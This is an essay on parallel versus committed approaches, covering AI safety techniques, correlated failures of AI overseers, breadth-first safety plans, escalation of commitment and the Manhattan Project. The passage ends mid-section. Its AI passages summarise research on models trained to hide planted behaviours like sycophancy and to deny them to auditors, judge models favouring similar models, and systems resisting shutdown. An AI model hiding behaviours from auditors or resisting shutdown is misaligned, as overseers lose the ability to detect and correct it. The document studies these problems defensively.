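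Dung and Mai's most practical suggestion is to combine debate with representation engineering. In their table, dangerous generalisation is the only condition that would clearly make both fail. But the safety tax differs from the other conditions because each added technique increases the total cost. If a company finds debate too expensive, it will also find the combination too expensive, and if it uses representation engineering alone, it has no protection against early deception.

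Some techniques are also hard to combine. Companies can easily combine RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong training and representation engineering. But debate and iterated amplification assume that a system learns its abilities and its alignment at the same time, whereas developers today build most of the abilities first, and Scientist AI needs a new design. So apart from representation engineering, the techniques with the most unusual weaknesses are also the hardest to add as layers. Some may be more useful as alternatives, and Dung and Mai suggest keeping some methods in reserve. For example, if resistance to being shut down became a serious problem, developers could switch to a training method designed to produce systems that don't resist.

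Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and say that neither list is complete. They left out monitoring, safety testing and government controls, which may fail for other reasons. They also did not estimate how likely each condition is, so a technique with one likely weakness could be worse than a technique with four unlikely ones.

### Do safety methods fail together in practice?

Some of the clearest measurements come from software. To make a critical program more reliable, engineers can have several teams write it separately, then take a vote among the versions' answers. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson asked 27 programmers at two universities to each independently write a program for deciding whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated.

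In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write code. They tested 48 programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions. Voting in groups of three still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 had no failures.

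Voting needs a majority of the programs to be right, which is stricter than needing one success. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of voting's benefit is lost to shared failures, using twelve language models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, that share fell below 30%. Changing the model helped much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cautions that these results have not yet been peer reviewed.

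Shared mistakes also matter when one AI system supervises another, as in RLAIF and weak-to-strong training. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that a strong model learned more from a weak supervisor when the two made different mistakes. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the study controlled for accuracy. Models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities increased. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that models agreed more on wrong answers when they were more accurate or came from the same developer. Both studies used models that are now well behind the best available, so the trend may have changed.

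In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested tools for finding hidden behaviour in AI models. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country, and trained it not to admit the behaviour. An AI investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58% with the best additional tool. The tools differed in which behaviours they helped find. With a set of automated test conversations, the investigator identified deference to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

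The tools gave little help on the models that were hardest to audit. These models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing it. Nine of the twelve tools did worse on them than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. On models that received the same training against confession but had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, the best tool still succeeded in 82.6% of runs. So a combination of training methods could make nearly all the tools fail at once. Sheshadri and colleagues tested the tools one at a time, and using several together might have worked better. The behaviours were also planted deliberately, which may make them easier to find than ones that arise naturally.

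Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that safeguards around a single language model did not fail independently either, though adding a layer can still help.

More researchers don't guarantee more variety. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes 1,601 methods that AI research agents proposed for fixing known problems. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, 98% of the methods trained a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour better answers over worse ones. The agents mostly followed the dominant literature, and their methods grew less varied as a run went on.

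None of these experiments tested Dung and Mai's seven techniques against each other. But in every experiment that measured failures, the methods or models tended to fail together, so a planner should have evidence before assuming that plans will fail independently. The software results also show that imperfect variety can still be worth having.

### Breadth-first plans

MichaelDickens (2026) argues in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, that AI safety plans rely too heavily on long chains of assumptions. He calls plans that need every assumption to hold depth-first. A breadth-first plan includes several actions that need different conditions. For example, action X needs condition A, Y works without A but needs B, and Z works without either but needs C, so the plan can still work if two of the three conditions fail.

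His main example is Google's safety plan from April 2025, which he considers the best from any leading AI company. He counts eight conditions it depends on. AI must improve at a fairly predictable pace, and there must be time to respond to new capabilities. Somebody must be able to tell what level of capability is dangerous, and tests must reveal dangerous capabilities. The other four concern using AI to do alignment research. Google must be able to align the AI that does this work, or spot misalignment easily, or manage without aligning it. It must devote enough computing power to alignment rather than to more profitable uses. An AI useful enough for the work must not threaten human survival, and an AI short of superintelligence must be able to solve alignment.

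The post gives no probabilities, but if each of the eight conditions had a 90% chance of holding and all were independent, the chance that all eight hold would be 0.9^8, or about 43%. Without independence, it could be anywhere from 20%, if no two ever fail together, to 90%, if they always fail together. Some of the conditions are clearly related in ways that push it above 43%. Predictable progress makes it more likely that there will be time to respond, and an AI that Google has aligned is less likely to threaten human survival. Correlation therefore helps a plan that needs every condition to hold, but hurts a portfolio that needs only one plan to work. MichaelDickens notes that the aim is to make the joint probability as high as possible, and that counting conditions is only a rough guide to it.

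Not all eight conditions are necessary, either. The one about aligning the AI researcher can be met in any of three ways. If nobody can tell exactly when a capability becomes dangerous, Google could act earlier and accept some false alarms. If Google spends too little on alignment, another organisation might do the work. MichaelDickens also quotes a second line of defence in Google's plan, meant to limit the harm from a misaligned model. But he says the plan has many more conditions than he lists, so his count is more useful for finding weak points than for estimating the chance of failure. He drafted the post soon after Google published its plan, and wasn't sure how far companies' plans had changed by the time he posted it in June 2026.

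The case for breadth requires the actions to depend on different conditions, though it doesn't rely on the number eight. Suppose conditions A, B and C each have a 60% chance of holding, and each action succeeds whenever its condition holds. The chance that at least one action succeeds is 94% if the conditions are independent, but only 60% if all three are the same condition, such as whether AI companies will accept the cost of safety.

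MichaelDickens thinks breadth matters most at the top level of a plan, where the main routes to success divide. He wants companies to say what they will do if a step in their main plan fails, and governments to require plans for different speeds of AI progress. The broadest published plan he knows of is a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, which considers four possible futures and how each might turn out well. He also drew a flowchart of possible plans, but says it is incomplete and may be inaccurate.

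One reader of the post suggested combining many low-effort measures that don't interfere with each other. For example, people could publish stories and essays in which AI systems behave well, in the hope that models trained on them will do the same. The reader thought this was unlikely to have much effect alone but would be very easy to add to other strategies. It would still share a weakness with six of Dung and Mai's seven techniques, because it depends on how models generalise from their training.

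## What does committing early to one approach cost, and what does it save?

A director who keeps several approaches going can choose between them later, when she knows more. If she commits early, she gives up that choice, and how much she loses depends on how much she would have learned by waiting. Suppose the laboratory has two candidate vaccines, the killed virus and the protein, each with an independent 40% chance of working. Fully developing one costs $100 million, and a working vaccine is worth $300 million. The first period of work costs $15 million per vaccine and shows whether that vaccine will work. The second period costs the other $85 million, and after that there is no time to start again.

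If the director commits the full $100 million to the killed virus on the first day, her expected profit is

0.4 × 300 − 100 = $20 million

If she pays for the first period and continues only when the results are good, it is

0.4 × (300 − 85) − 15 = $71 million

The extra $51 million is the option value of being able to stop. It comes from the 60% of cases in which she avoids spending $85 million on a vaccine that doesn't work. She does better still if she starts both vaccines and then finishes one that works, if there is one:

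0.64 × (300 − 85) − 30 = $107.6 million

Early work on the protein adds $36.6 million to the expected profit, although the laboratory never finishes more than one vaccine.

These gains shrink if early results are less reliable. If they are right only 80% of the time, for good and bad vaccines alike, starting one vaccine is worth about $44 million and starting both about $61 million. If early results are uninformative, the option is worthless, and the director should put $100 million into one vaccine because finishing both would lose $8 million on average.

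Klein (1962) drew the same distinction for weapons projects in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*. If a manager can learn nothing until she has spent the whole $100 million, she may as well act as if her first estimates were right. But if $15 or $20 million of early work would greatly reduce the uncertainty, she should try to rule out approaches quickly and cheaply, as a detective rules out suspects.

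### How military aircraft turned out

Klein thought that managers could usually learn a lot early. He relied mainly on about fifty case studies of military projects that he and his RAND colleagues had carried out. One study covered six fighter planes, each designed for a particular mission and around a particular engine. Four ended up with different engines, three with different electronics, and three in quite different roles. Five needed extensive changes to the airframe. Only one plane had the parts and the role that its designers had planned, and even that one mattered less than they intended, because a fighter developed for something else could do its job about as well.

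The same thing happened with other weapons. Of 24 systems that Klein's group examined, only three finished with the engine originally chosen for them, and nine had three or more engines at one time or another. The group also studied a dozen radar programmes, almost all based on principles engineers already knew well. In ten of them, the work after the first full-scale test cost several times as much as the work before it.

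An early decision about the exact design was therefore unlikely to last, and Klein argued that it also did harm while it lasted. Engineers who must hit a precise target have less freedom to improve the parts they work on. If a guidance system turns out to weigh four times what its designers estimated, engineers may have to change the rest of the missile as well. Klein believed that engineers would usually build a better engine with the same effort if their target were looser, but he admitted he couldn't prove this to a sceptic.

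His evidence on learning is more concrete. For eight missile programmes, he compared 35 forecasts of the completion date with the actual dates. In seven programmes the forecasts improved fairly steadily as work progressed, and in the eighth they got worse first. Early results from a study of 22 weapon systems showed cost estimates improving at a similar rate. Because the early stages are the cheapest, managers learned even faster relative to the money they spent. For a jet engine, testing a preliminary model cost perhaps $5 to $15 million and predicted performance much better than a design study did. Serious problems could still appear after $150 million had been spent, but a company could usually tell whether the engine would be good by the time it had spent a third to a half of the budget.

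In a published comment on Klein's paper, Scherer agreed that early learning would be a strong reason to pursue several approaches, but pointed out that a project has many unknowns, which become clear at different rates. A vaccine team, for example, may learn within months whether animals develop an immune response, but find out about rare side effects only after a very large trial. In the first period, the director learns something about every vaccine, but perhaps not about the problem that will make it fail.

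Klein studied mostly ambitious military projects rather than a random sample, and he expected much less uncertainty in something like a transport plane. He noticed that the most successful programmes started with a loose definition of the system, tested hardware early and tried several solutions to the hard problems. This observation fits his argument, but he gave no figures to support the observation.

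### Lock-in

The option to switch is worth less if switching is expensive. Suppose the director starts both vaccines but hires staff and buys equipment mainly for the killed virus, so that moving to the protein later costs an extra $100 million. There is a 24% chance that the killed virus fails and the protein works, in which case she will need to switch. Early work on the protein then adds $12.6 million to her expected profit instead of $36.6 million. If switching costs more than about $152 million, the early work isn't worth doing.

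Some of the harm from committing early comes from equipment. According to Klein, British companies that built both aircraft and engines usually planned their aircraft around their own engines but could seldom use the two together. Skills can also tie people to an early choice. A scientist who has spent ten years growing viruses would be a beginner at making proteins, so she may get further with her old method even after it has become the worse one. This is a good reason for her to keep using it, but it also means an early choice can decide what she works on for the rest of her career.

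Lock-in is different from the *sunk cost fallacy*, the mistake of continuing because of money already spent. The $15 million that the laboratory spent on a failed first period is no reason to spend another $85 million. But a factory that can make only killed vaccines makes the next killed vaccine cheaper, and the director should take that into account while ignoring what the factory cost.

Reputation is harder to classify. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) points out that a manager whose career depends on avoiding visible mistakes may keep supporting a project until it succeeds. This can make sense for the manager even though it is bad for the company. The company's money is already sunk, but stopping could still damage the manager's reputation.

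### Do people put more into a failing choice?

Psychologists use the term *escalation of commitment* for continuing to invest in a course of action that is going badly. The best-known experiment on it is in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), where 240 business students played a company's financial officer. Some first chose which of two divisions should get $10 million for research and development, while the others were told that an earlier officer had chosen. Staw then showed everyone five years of results, in which either the chosen division had recovered and the other had declined further, or the reverse. Finally, each student divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

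The students who had made the first choice themselves gave their division an average of 64.8% of the new money when it had done badly and 46.0% when it had done well. This pattern was much weaker among those who had inherited the choice. Staw explained the pattern as *self-justification*, in which people put more money into their own bad decision to prove that it was right.

Many later studies repeated or extended this result, but several others did not find it. Armstrong and colleagues expected the same result when they adapted Staw's case to advertising and product design. They ran seven comparisons with 365 students, all of whom had made the first choice themselves. On average, the students reinvested 54% after bad results and 55% after good ones. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, also tested 365 people and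 found that the participants put more money into whichever project looked more promising.

The closest replication is *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, by Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025). They registered their plans in advance and analysed the answers of 400 people recruited online. The table gives the average amount, out of $20 million, that participants put into the division chosen at the start.

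| | Good results | Bad results |
|---|---|---|
| Participant made the first choice | $11.5 million | $8.4 million |
| Somebody else made it | $9.0 million | $7.0 million |

As in Staw's experiment, people gave more money to a division they had picked themselves, by about 0.4 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. But they gave less after bad results, the opposite of what Staw found, and having picked the division did not make them respond to failure by investing more. Even people who had picked a failing division put most of the new money into the other one.

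Dhanda and colleagues also tried to repeat a later experiment, in which people imagined a $10 bet that a bus would arrive soon. In the original, those who had made the bet themselves were more eager to continue it. Dhanda and colleagues found no such effect among 568 new participants. The evidence that people favour their own past choices is therefore mixed, and so is the evidence that failure makes them invest even more.

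Experiments using Staw's task also can't show that investing more after bad results is a mistake, even when people do it. Armstrong and colleagues note that the students had too little information to make a sound choice, and a good case existed for investing in either division. In one of their own experiments, 61% of the students said they would have liked more information. Giving more money to a struggling research programme may be sensible if research takes longer than five years to pay off.

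Dropping a good approach is also an error, although it leaves less evidence behind. Studies of *escalation*, or persisting with a failing project, rarely examine this error. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* reports that most of these studies use hypothetical scenarios, in which nobody's money or career is at stake. Two experiments with innovation managers by Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that managers who had persisted with a failing project responded to the next one differently from managers who had abandoned a promising one.

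One remedy is to let somebody else decide whether to continue. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested this in a working organisation and found that it helped under some conditions. This fits the part of Staw's finding that has held up best, because a new decision-maker has no earlier choice to defend.

### Getting stuck on a first design

Early commitment can also affect which alternatives people think of. In *Design Fixation*, Jansson and Smith (1991) gave design problems to engineering students and professional engineers, and showed half of them an example solution with known flaws. This group produced about as many designs as the others, but more of their designs copied the example's features, including its flaws. In one problem, students were told to design a spill-proof coffee cup without a straw. Those who had seen an example with a straw were more likely to draw one anyway.

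Later work suggests that design fixation depends on who is designing and what they see. Purcell and Gero (1996), in *Design and Other Types of Fixation*, found it in mechanical engineers but much less in industrial designers, whose training puts more emphasis on producing something different. Linsey and colleagues (2010) found that university teachers of engineering design also fixated and were only partly aware of it.

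The participants in these experiments had no money or reputation invested in the example and had only looked at it for a few minutes. So a laboratory that wants a second approach with different weaknesses may do better to ask people who haven't seen the first. But these were short exercises, and a team that works on a problem for years has many more chances to notice that it is copying.

### The amyloid hypothesis

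Alzheimer's research is a disputed example of field-wide lock-in. Since the early 1990s, the leading explanation has been the *amyloid hypothesis*, which holds that the disease begins when a protein fragment called amyloid-beta builds up in the brain. Companies spent decades developing drugs to remove amyloid-beta or stop it forming, but one after another failed to help patients.

The journalist Sharon Begley criticized Alzheimer's research in a 2019 article for the medical news site STAT, *The Maddening Saga of How an Alzheimer's "Cabal" Thwarted Progress Toward a Cure for Decades*. Researchers with other ideas told her that supporters of the amyloid hypothesis had turned down their papers and grant applications and had discouraged investors. By this account, the people who judged new proposals had built their careers on amyloid, so each failed trial led to another amyloid trial with a stronger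 drug or patients at an earlier stage of the disease.

Supporters can now point to two antibodies that clear amyloid from the brain and slow the disease. Van Dyck and colleagues (2023), in *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease*, gave 1,795 people lecanemab or a placebo for 18 months. On an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, the treated group got worse by 1.21 points and the placebo group by 1.66, a difference of 0.45 points, or 27%. Sims and colleagues (2023), in *Donanemab in Early Symptomatic Alzheimer Disease*, tested donanemab on 1,736 people and found a difference of 0.70 points on the same scale, or 29%. Both drugs can cause brain swelling, which scans showed in about 13% of people on lecanemab and 24% of those on donanemab.

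The trials are good evidence that amyloid has some role in the disease. If the field had dropped the hypothesis after its first ten failures, these drugs would probably not exist. Critics reply that patients and families may not notice a half-point difference on an 18-point scale, and that decades of work and much money have produced only a modest benefit.

Neither side can settle the charge of crowding out in this way, because it concerns treatments that nobody developed. We would need to know what research on inflammation, infection or other suspected causes would have found with more money. A modest success could mean that the hypothesis was the best one available, or that it was one of several that each deserved a share of the funding. Begley's interviews are good evidence that some researchers struggled to get support, but every field rejects most proposals, including many that the applicants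 strongly believe in.

### Enough people, money and skill

The amyloid trials also show why it can be necessary to concentrate on one approach. Detecting a difference of half a point took many years and very large trials, and researchers would have missed it if they had divided the same patients among ten treatments.

Every approach has a *minimum useful scale*, the smallest amount of work that can show whether it is any good. In the example at the start, this is the first period of work, which costs $15 million per vaccine. With $30 million, the laboratory can take both vaccines through that period. With $20 million it can afford only one, and giving each team $10 million would leave both experiments unfinished, without showing whether either vaccine is any good. The minimum differs greatly between fields. Klein found that preliminary tests of a missile guidance system cost a much smaller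 share of the whole project than those of a large solid-fuel engine, so it was cheaper to try several approaches to guidance.

Once the first team has the minimum funding it needs, adding a second team often helps more than giving the first extra money. Suppose the director spends the $30 million on the killed virus alone, and this raises its chance of success from 40% to 50%. Her expected profit is $77.5 million, below the $107.6 million from starting both. To match that, the extra $15 million would have to raise the chance to 64%. This could happen if the killed virus has a known problem that more staff could fix, but it is unlikely if nobody knows what the problem is.

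Commitment also lets people build skill. In Klein's account of jet engine compressor design, theory could predict performance only roughly, and success depended partly on the engineers' experience and partly on luck. Pursuing several designs reduces the dependence on luck, while staying in one field for a long time builds experience. Pratt & Whitney and Rolls-Royce did both. They specialised in engines for decades, but their principle was that "you never develop an engine with only one airplane in mind". An organisation can likewise commit to a skill that several approaches need without yet choosing among them.

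Committing early to one approach saves some coordination work. Three teams that share a laboratory have to agree on who uses the animals, equipment and freezer space, and someone has to compare results that the teams may have measured differently. A single team avoids most of this. But committing to a detailed design also creates coordination work, because each surprise in one part of the design forces changes in the others.

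### Duplicated work

When organisations each decide for themselves what to research, too many may work on the same problem. Tandon (1983), in *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*, used a simple probability model to show how this can happen. Some duplication is worthwhile because it raises the chance that somebody succeeds, but competing firms may duplicate far more work than this justifies.

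Scherer's rule from the earlier calculation shows why. When an approach costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of success, and success is worth $20 million, a single director should fund seven approaches. Now suppose that each approach belongs to a different firm and the whole $20 million goes to one of those that succeed, chosen at random. With n firms in the race, each can expect to receive

20 × (1 − 0.8^n) / n million dollars

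A firm's expected winnings exceed the $1 million cost of entering until 19 firms have joined. Seven approaches would have produced an expected gain of $8.8 million after costs, while nineteen produce only $0.7 million. Each new firm counts its own chance of the prize as a gain, although most of that chance is taken from firms already in the race.

The result depends on how much of the benefit the winner can keep. If competitors copy the discovery and the winner gets only $8 million of the $20 million, five firms enter, two fewer than would be best. In Tandon's model, research can be excessive even when firms can't keep all the benefit. When firms in the model discover different things, each may do less research than would be best for society, yet the total is too high because too many firms have entered.

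A director who controls all the teams can avoid this by stopping at seven. A field without a director may also avoid it, because researchers who are paid by grants do not always compete for a single prize. When they do compete to publish first on a fashionable question, one group's early commitment can save money if the others see it and choose something else.

### Do backup plans reduce effort?

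Another argument for commitment is that people try harder when they have nothing to fall back on. Shin and Milkman (2016) tested this in four experiments in *How backup plans can harm goal pursuit*. Participants who did well at unscrambling sentences could earn a snack, permission to skip a five-minute task, or an extra dollar. Before starting, some participants had to think about what they would do if they didn't get the reward, such as where else on campus they could find free food.

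| Reward | Participants | Sentences solved with a backup plan | Sentences solved without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snack | 160 | 4.21 | 4.48 |
| Skipping a task | 119 | 6.67 | 7.23 |
| Skipping a task | 368 | 6.80 | 7.14 |
| One dollar | 134 | 2.38 | 3.32 |

People with a backup plan did worse in every experiment, by 5% to 8% in the first three and 28% in the last. Shin and Milkman also ruled out two simpler explanations. In the second experiment, another group only read about easy ways to save five minutes, to test whether the reward now seemed less valuable. In the third, another group listed things they could do with five spare minutes, to test whether thinking up ideas had tired people out. Both groups did about as well as people given no extra instructions.

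In the last experiment, people with a backup plan also reported wanting the dollar less, which statistically accounted for part of the difference. But they answered after the task, so some may have said they cared less because they had done badly. The results of the first three experiments only just reached statistical significance, so the effect may be smaller than it looks.

These experiments apply to parallel approaches less than they first seem to, because Shin and Milkman define a backup plan as a way to reach a different goal once the first is out of reach. In their example, a doctoral student who wants an academic job has a backup plan to apply to Google if she doesn't get one. Applying to two kinds of university department at the same time would instead give her two routes to the same goal, and the director who starts both vaccines also has two routes to one goal. In an additional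 study, Shin and Milkman found that a second route to the same goal increased people's commitment to it, as earlier research had also found.

Her scientists may see it differently. A researcher on the killed-virus team may want that vaccine to succeed. If the protein works instead, the laboratory reaches its goal, but that researcher doesn't get the result she wanted. For her, the protein is a kind of backup plan made by other people. Shin and Milkman suggest that a backup plan may do less harm if somebody else made it or if it is clearly less attractive, but they did not test either idea.

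They also expect the effect only where success depends mainly on effort. Trying less hard reduces how many sentences a person unscrambles, but it doesn't change whether a protein is stable. Their tasks took about ten minutes, and scientists have many reasons to work hard besides the fear of having no alternative. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Backup Plans Backfire*, the psychologists Napolitano and Freund argue that backup plans sometimes support a person's efforts, but sometimes use up resources unnecessarily and make people less likely to persist with the first plan.

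In the vaccine example, the effect would have to be large to change the director's decision. Suppose starting both vaccines makes each team less committed and so less likely to succeed. Starting both is still better than starting one unless each team's chance of success falls from 40% to about 27% or lower. A relative loss of 5% to 8%, as in the first three experiments, would reduce it only to about 37%.

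### When is early commitment worth it?

The table below compares the expected profit from starting one vaccine with that from starting both, changing one assumption of the vaccine example at a time. In every case, the laboratory finishes at most one vaccine.

| Change to the example | Start one ($ million) | Start both ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 71.0 | 107.6 |
| Early results are right 80% of the time | 43.6 | 61.4 |
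| First period takes $50 million of the $100 million | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| First period takes $70 million of the $100 million | 38.0 | 32.8 |
| A working vaccine is worth only $150 million | 11.0 | 11.6 |
| Both vaccines work or both fail | 71.0 | 56.0 |
| Switching to the protein costs $160 million | 71.0 | 69.2 |
| Dividing the staff lowers each chance to 25% | 71.0 | 64.1 |

Starting both approaches is better if the first period takes less than about 63% of the total cost. This was the case for Klein's jet engines, which companies could usually judge after spending a third to a half of the budget. Committing to one approach is better when an experiment shows nothing until it is nearly finished. It is also better if the two approaches share their main weakness, if the organisation can't afford to switch, or if the organisation is so small that a second team would badly weaken the first. A lone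 researcher is much more likely to be in that last position than a laboratory with two full teams.

Several of these conditions can hold at once, and the director partly controls some of them. She can look for a cheaper first test, buy equipment that works for both vaccines, or ask the second team to avoid the first team's assumptions. Each of these steps makes it more worthwhile to pursue both vaccines. She can also commit fully to one once the first results are in, because keeping both options open has little value after she has learned most of what she could from doing so.

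On these figures, a director in a hurry should never work on only one vaccine, even though committing to one at the start lets the laboratory build a factory without waiting for results. Suppose she can skip the wait by paying the full $100 million for a vaccine on the first day. If the time saved makes a working vaccine worth up to about $128 million more, the best plan is still to start both and wait for the results. If it adds between about $128 million and $269 million, she should pay for one vaccine in full and for only the first period of the other, which she finishes if it works and the first one fails. Above that, the best plan is to pay for both in full and accept that at least one factory will probably go unused.

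## What happened when projects ran approaches in parallel?

The leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, did not know their odds, unlike the director of the imaginary vaccine laboratory. In October 1942 General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge, asked his scientists how accurately they could estimate the amount of material a bomb would need. They answered that they were probably right to within a factor of ten. Lenfle quotes Groves comparing himself to a caterer who must be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

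### Five routes to bomb material

An atomic bomb needs a material whose atoms split and release particles called neutrons, which then split more atoms in a chain reaction. Physicists knew of two candidates, uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest, because the atoms differ slightly in weight. Plutonium has to be made in a nuclear reactor, which physicists then called a pile.

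In the spring of 1942 the project had five methods to choose from. Three of them separated uranium:

- *Gaseous diffusion* pumped uranium gas through barriers with microscopic holes, which lighter atoms pass slightly more easily.
- The *centrifuge* spun the gas so that heavier atoms moved outwards.
- The *electromagnetic* method used magnets to bend a beam of charged atoms, which turns the lighter ones more sharply.

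The other two were piles for making plutonium, one with graphite to slow the neutrons and one with heavy water. Scherer puts the expected cost of each method at about $100 million.

Opinions about the best method kept changing. In December 1941 gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge looked strongest. By March 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, was telling President Roosevelt that the electromagnetic method might be a short cut. Meanwhile, engineers were struggling to make a barrier for gaseous diffusion that would not corrode. On 23 May the scientists in charge of the programme recommended taking every method to the pilot-plant stage and planning full production. According to Gosling's official history, *The Manhattan Project* (2010), they could not identify a clear front-runner and did not want to abandon any method.

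James Conant, the chemist who worked most closely with Bush, explained the reasoning in a letter that spring. All five methods looked equally promising, but unforeseen delays could easily make one six months or a year slower than another. If the project dropped some now, it might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Conant worried more about delay than outright failure because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first.

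By autumn 1942 the electromagnetic method was in the lead, and the scientific committee considered spending all its money on that method until Conant talked the members out of it. The centrifuge was doing worst. Vibration kept breaking the test machines, and a full plant would have needed tens of thousands of them. On 12 November the project's military committee cancelled the centrifuge and moved the remaining methods to full-scale construction without pilot plants.

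A few weeks later, a review committee of industrial engineers ranked gaseous diffusion first again. It calculated that an electromagnetic plant would need at least 22,000 separation units to produce a kilogram of uranium-235 a day, and recommended building only 110. Conant disagreed, because a gaseous diffusion plant could not supply any enriched uranium until it was complete, whereas an electromagnetic plant might produce enough for a bomb in 1944. The two sides compromised on the size of the electromagnetic plant.

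Bush (1942), in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, admitted that the leaders had hoped to narrow the methods to one or two by December, but they still had three and did not think it safe to drop another. The table compares the construction costs Bush reported with what each route had cost by the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

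| Route | Estimate in December 1942 | Spent by the end of 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | $150 million | $512 million |
| Electromagnetic | $10 million (small plant) | $478 million |
| Plutonium | $100 million | $390 million |
| Thermal diffusion | Not in the plan | $16 million |

The electromagnetic plant cost nearly 50 times the estimate, mainly because the project kept enlarging it. In 1943 the bomb designers warned that a bomb would need three times as much material as they had thought, so Groves doubled the size of the plant.

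### The bomb design that failed

Scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory, led by Robert Oppenheimer, also worked on several bomb designs at once. Their first priority was a gun that fired one piece of nuclear material into another. They thought it would work with both uranium and plutonium, and put most of their effort into the plutonium version. A small group worked on a backup, *implosion*, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium from all sides. An even smaller group studied a fusion bomb, which nobody expected to be ready during the war.

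In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor. Its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples, which had come from a particle accelerator. A gun that fired one piece of plutonium into another would be too slow, because the chain reaction would start before the pieces met and the bomb would fizzle. The scientists kept measuring until July, but the result did not change. The project now had no bomb that could use its plutonium, and it had far too little uranium-235 for the gun design that worked with uranium.

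Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory within two weeks and moved most of its staff to implosion. The backup group had already done important experiments, although some scientists still doubted that implosion was possible. Oppenheimer also arranged to wind down the plutonium gun so that the laboratory could return to it within the next month without losing more than a month's work. The scientists settled the implosion design in about February 1945 and tested it successfully on 16 July.

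The uranium plants had problems too. The first electromagnetic units leaked, shifted out of alignment and short-circuited, and the gaseous diffusion engineers still had no good barrier. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested adding *thermal diffusion*, which uses a temperature difference to separate the atoms. The project had rejected this method at the start, but a US Navy physicist had kept developing it. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant.

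Thermal diffusion could enrich uranium only slightly, but its product could be fed into the other plants. By the spring of 1945 uranium was passing through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then the electromagnetic plant. Lenfle thinks that linking the methods very probably saved the uranium bomb. They could be linked because they all produced the same material at different levels of enrichment. Two vaccines that each fail to protect people usually can't be combined this way.

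### What did the parallel work cost and save?

In December 1942 Bush estimated that the whole programme would cost about $400 million. Gosling puts actual spending by the end of the war at about $2.2 billion. Not all of the increase came from running methods in parallel, since the bombs needed more material than expected and Groves often paid extra for speed. Many of the breakdowns in the electromagnetic plant happened because the project had skipped the pilot plant, a step it could also have skipped if it had pursued only one method.

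Some of the parallel work turned out to be unnecessary. Bush's plan included $20 million for heavy-water plants, partly in case graphite proved unsuitable, but the big plutonium reactors all used graphite. The project also dropped the centrifuge, a good method that could not be ready in time to be useful during the war. Scherer notes that poorer countries later came to prefer it.

The Manhattan Project's largest hedge was to pursue both uranium and plutonium bombs, though in hindsight it could have relied on plutonium alone. It tested a plutonium bomb on 16 July 1945, three weeks before it dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August. Had Groves backed only plutonium, he would have saved most of the nearly $1.2 billion spent on the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and would probably have had a bomb just as soon. But in the summer of 1944 both routes looked close to failure. If the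 project had pursued only one, it would have had nothing to fall back on, and its leaders couldn't have known that the route they had chosen would recover.

The backup bomb design mattered more. If nobody had worked on implosion before July 1944, the plutonium from a $390 million plant, one of the project's most expensive investments, would have been useless until someone worked out how to make it explode. The early implosion work was one of the project's cheapest hedges, because the group was small and the entire Los Alamos laboratory had cost only $74 million by the end of 1945.

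Lenfle credits the parallel strategy with greatly improving the project's odds. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the history by how much. Germany's failed attempt to develop an atomic bomb is not a fair test of pursuing a single method, because by Gosling's account its government never formed a coherent strategy.

### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the US government started Operation Warp Speed to develop and manufacture Covid-19 vaccines faster. At the time, no single path to a safe and effective vaccine was known, according to *The Covid-19 pandemic in the United States*. The programme aimed to have up to 300 million doses ready by mid-2021.

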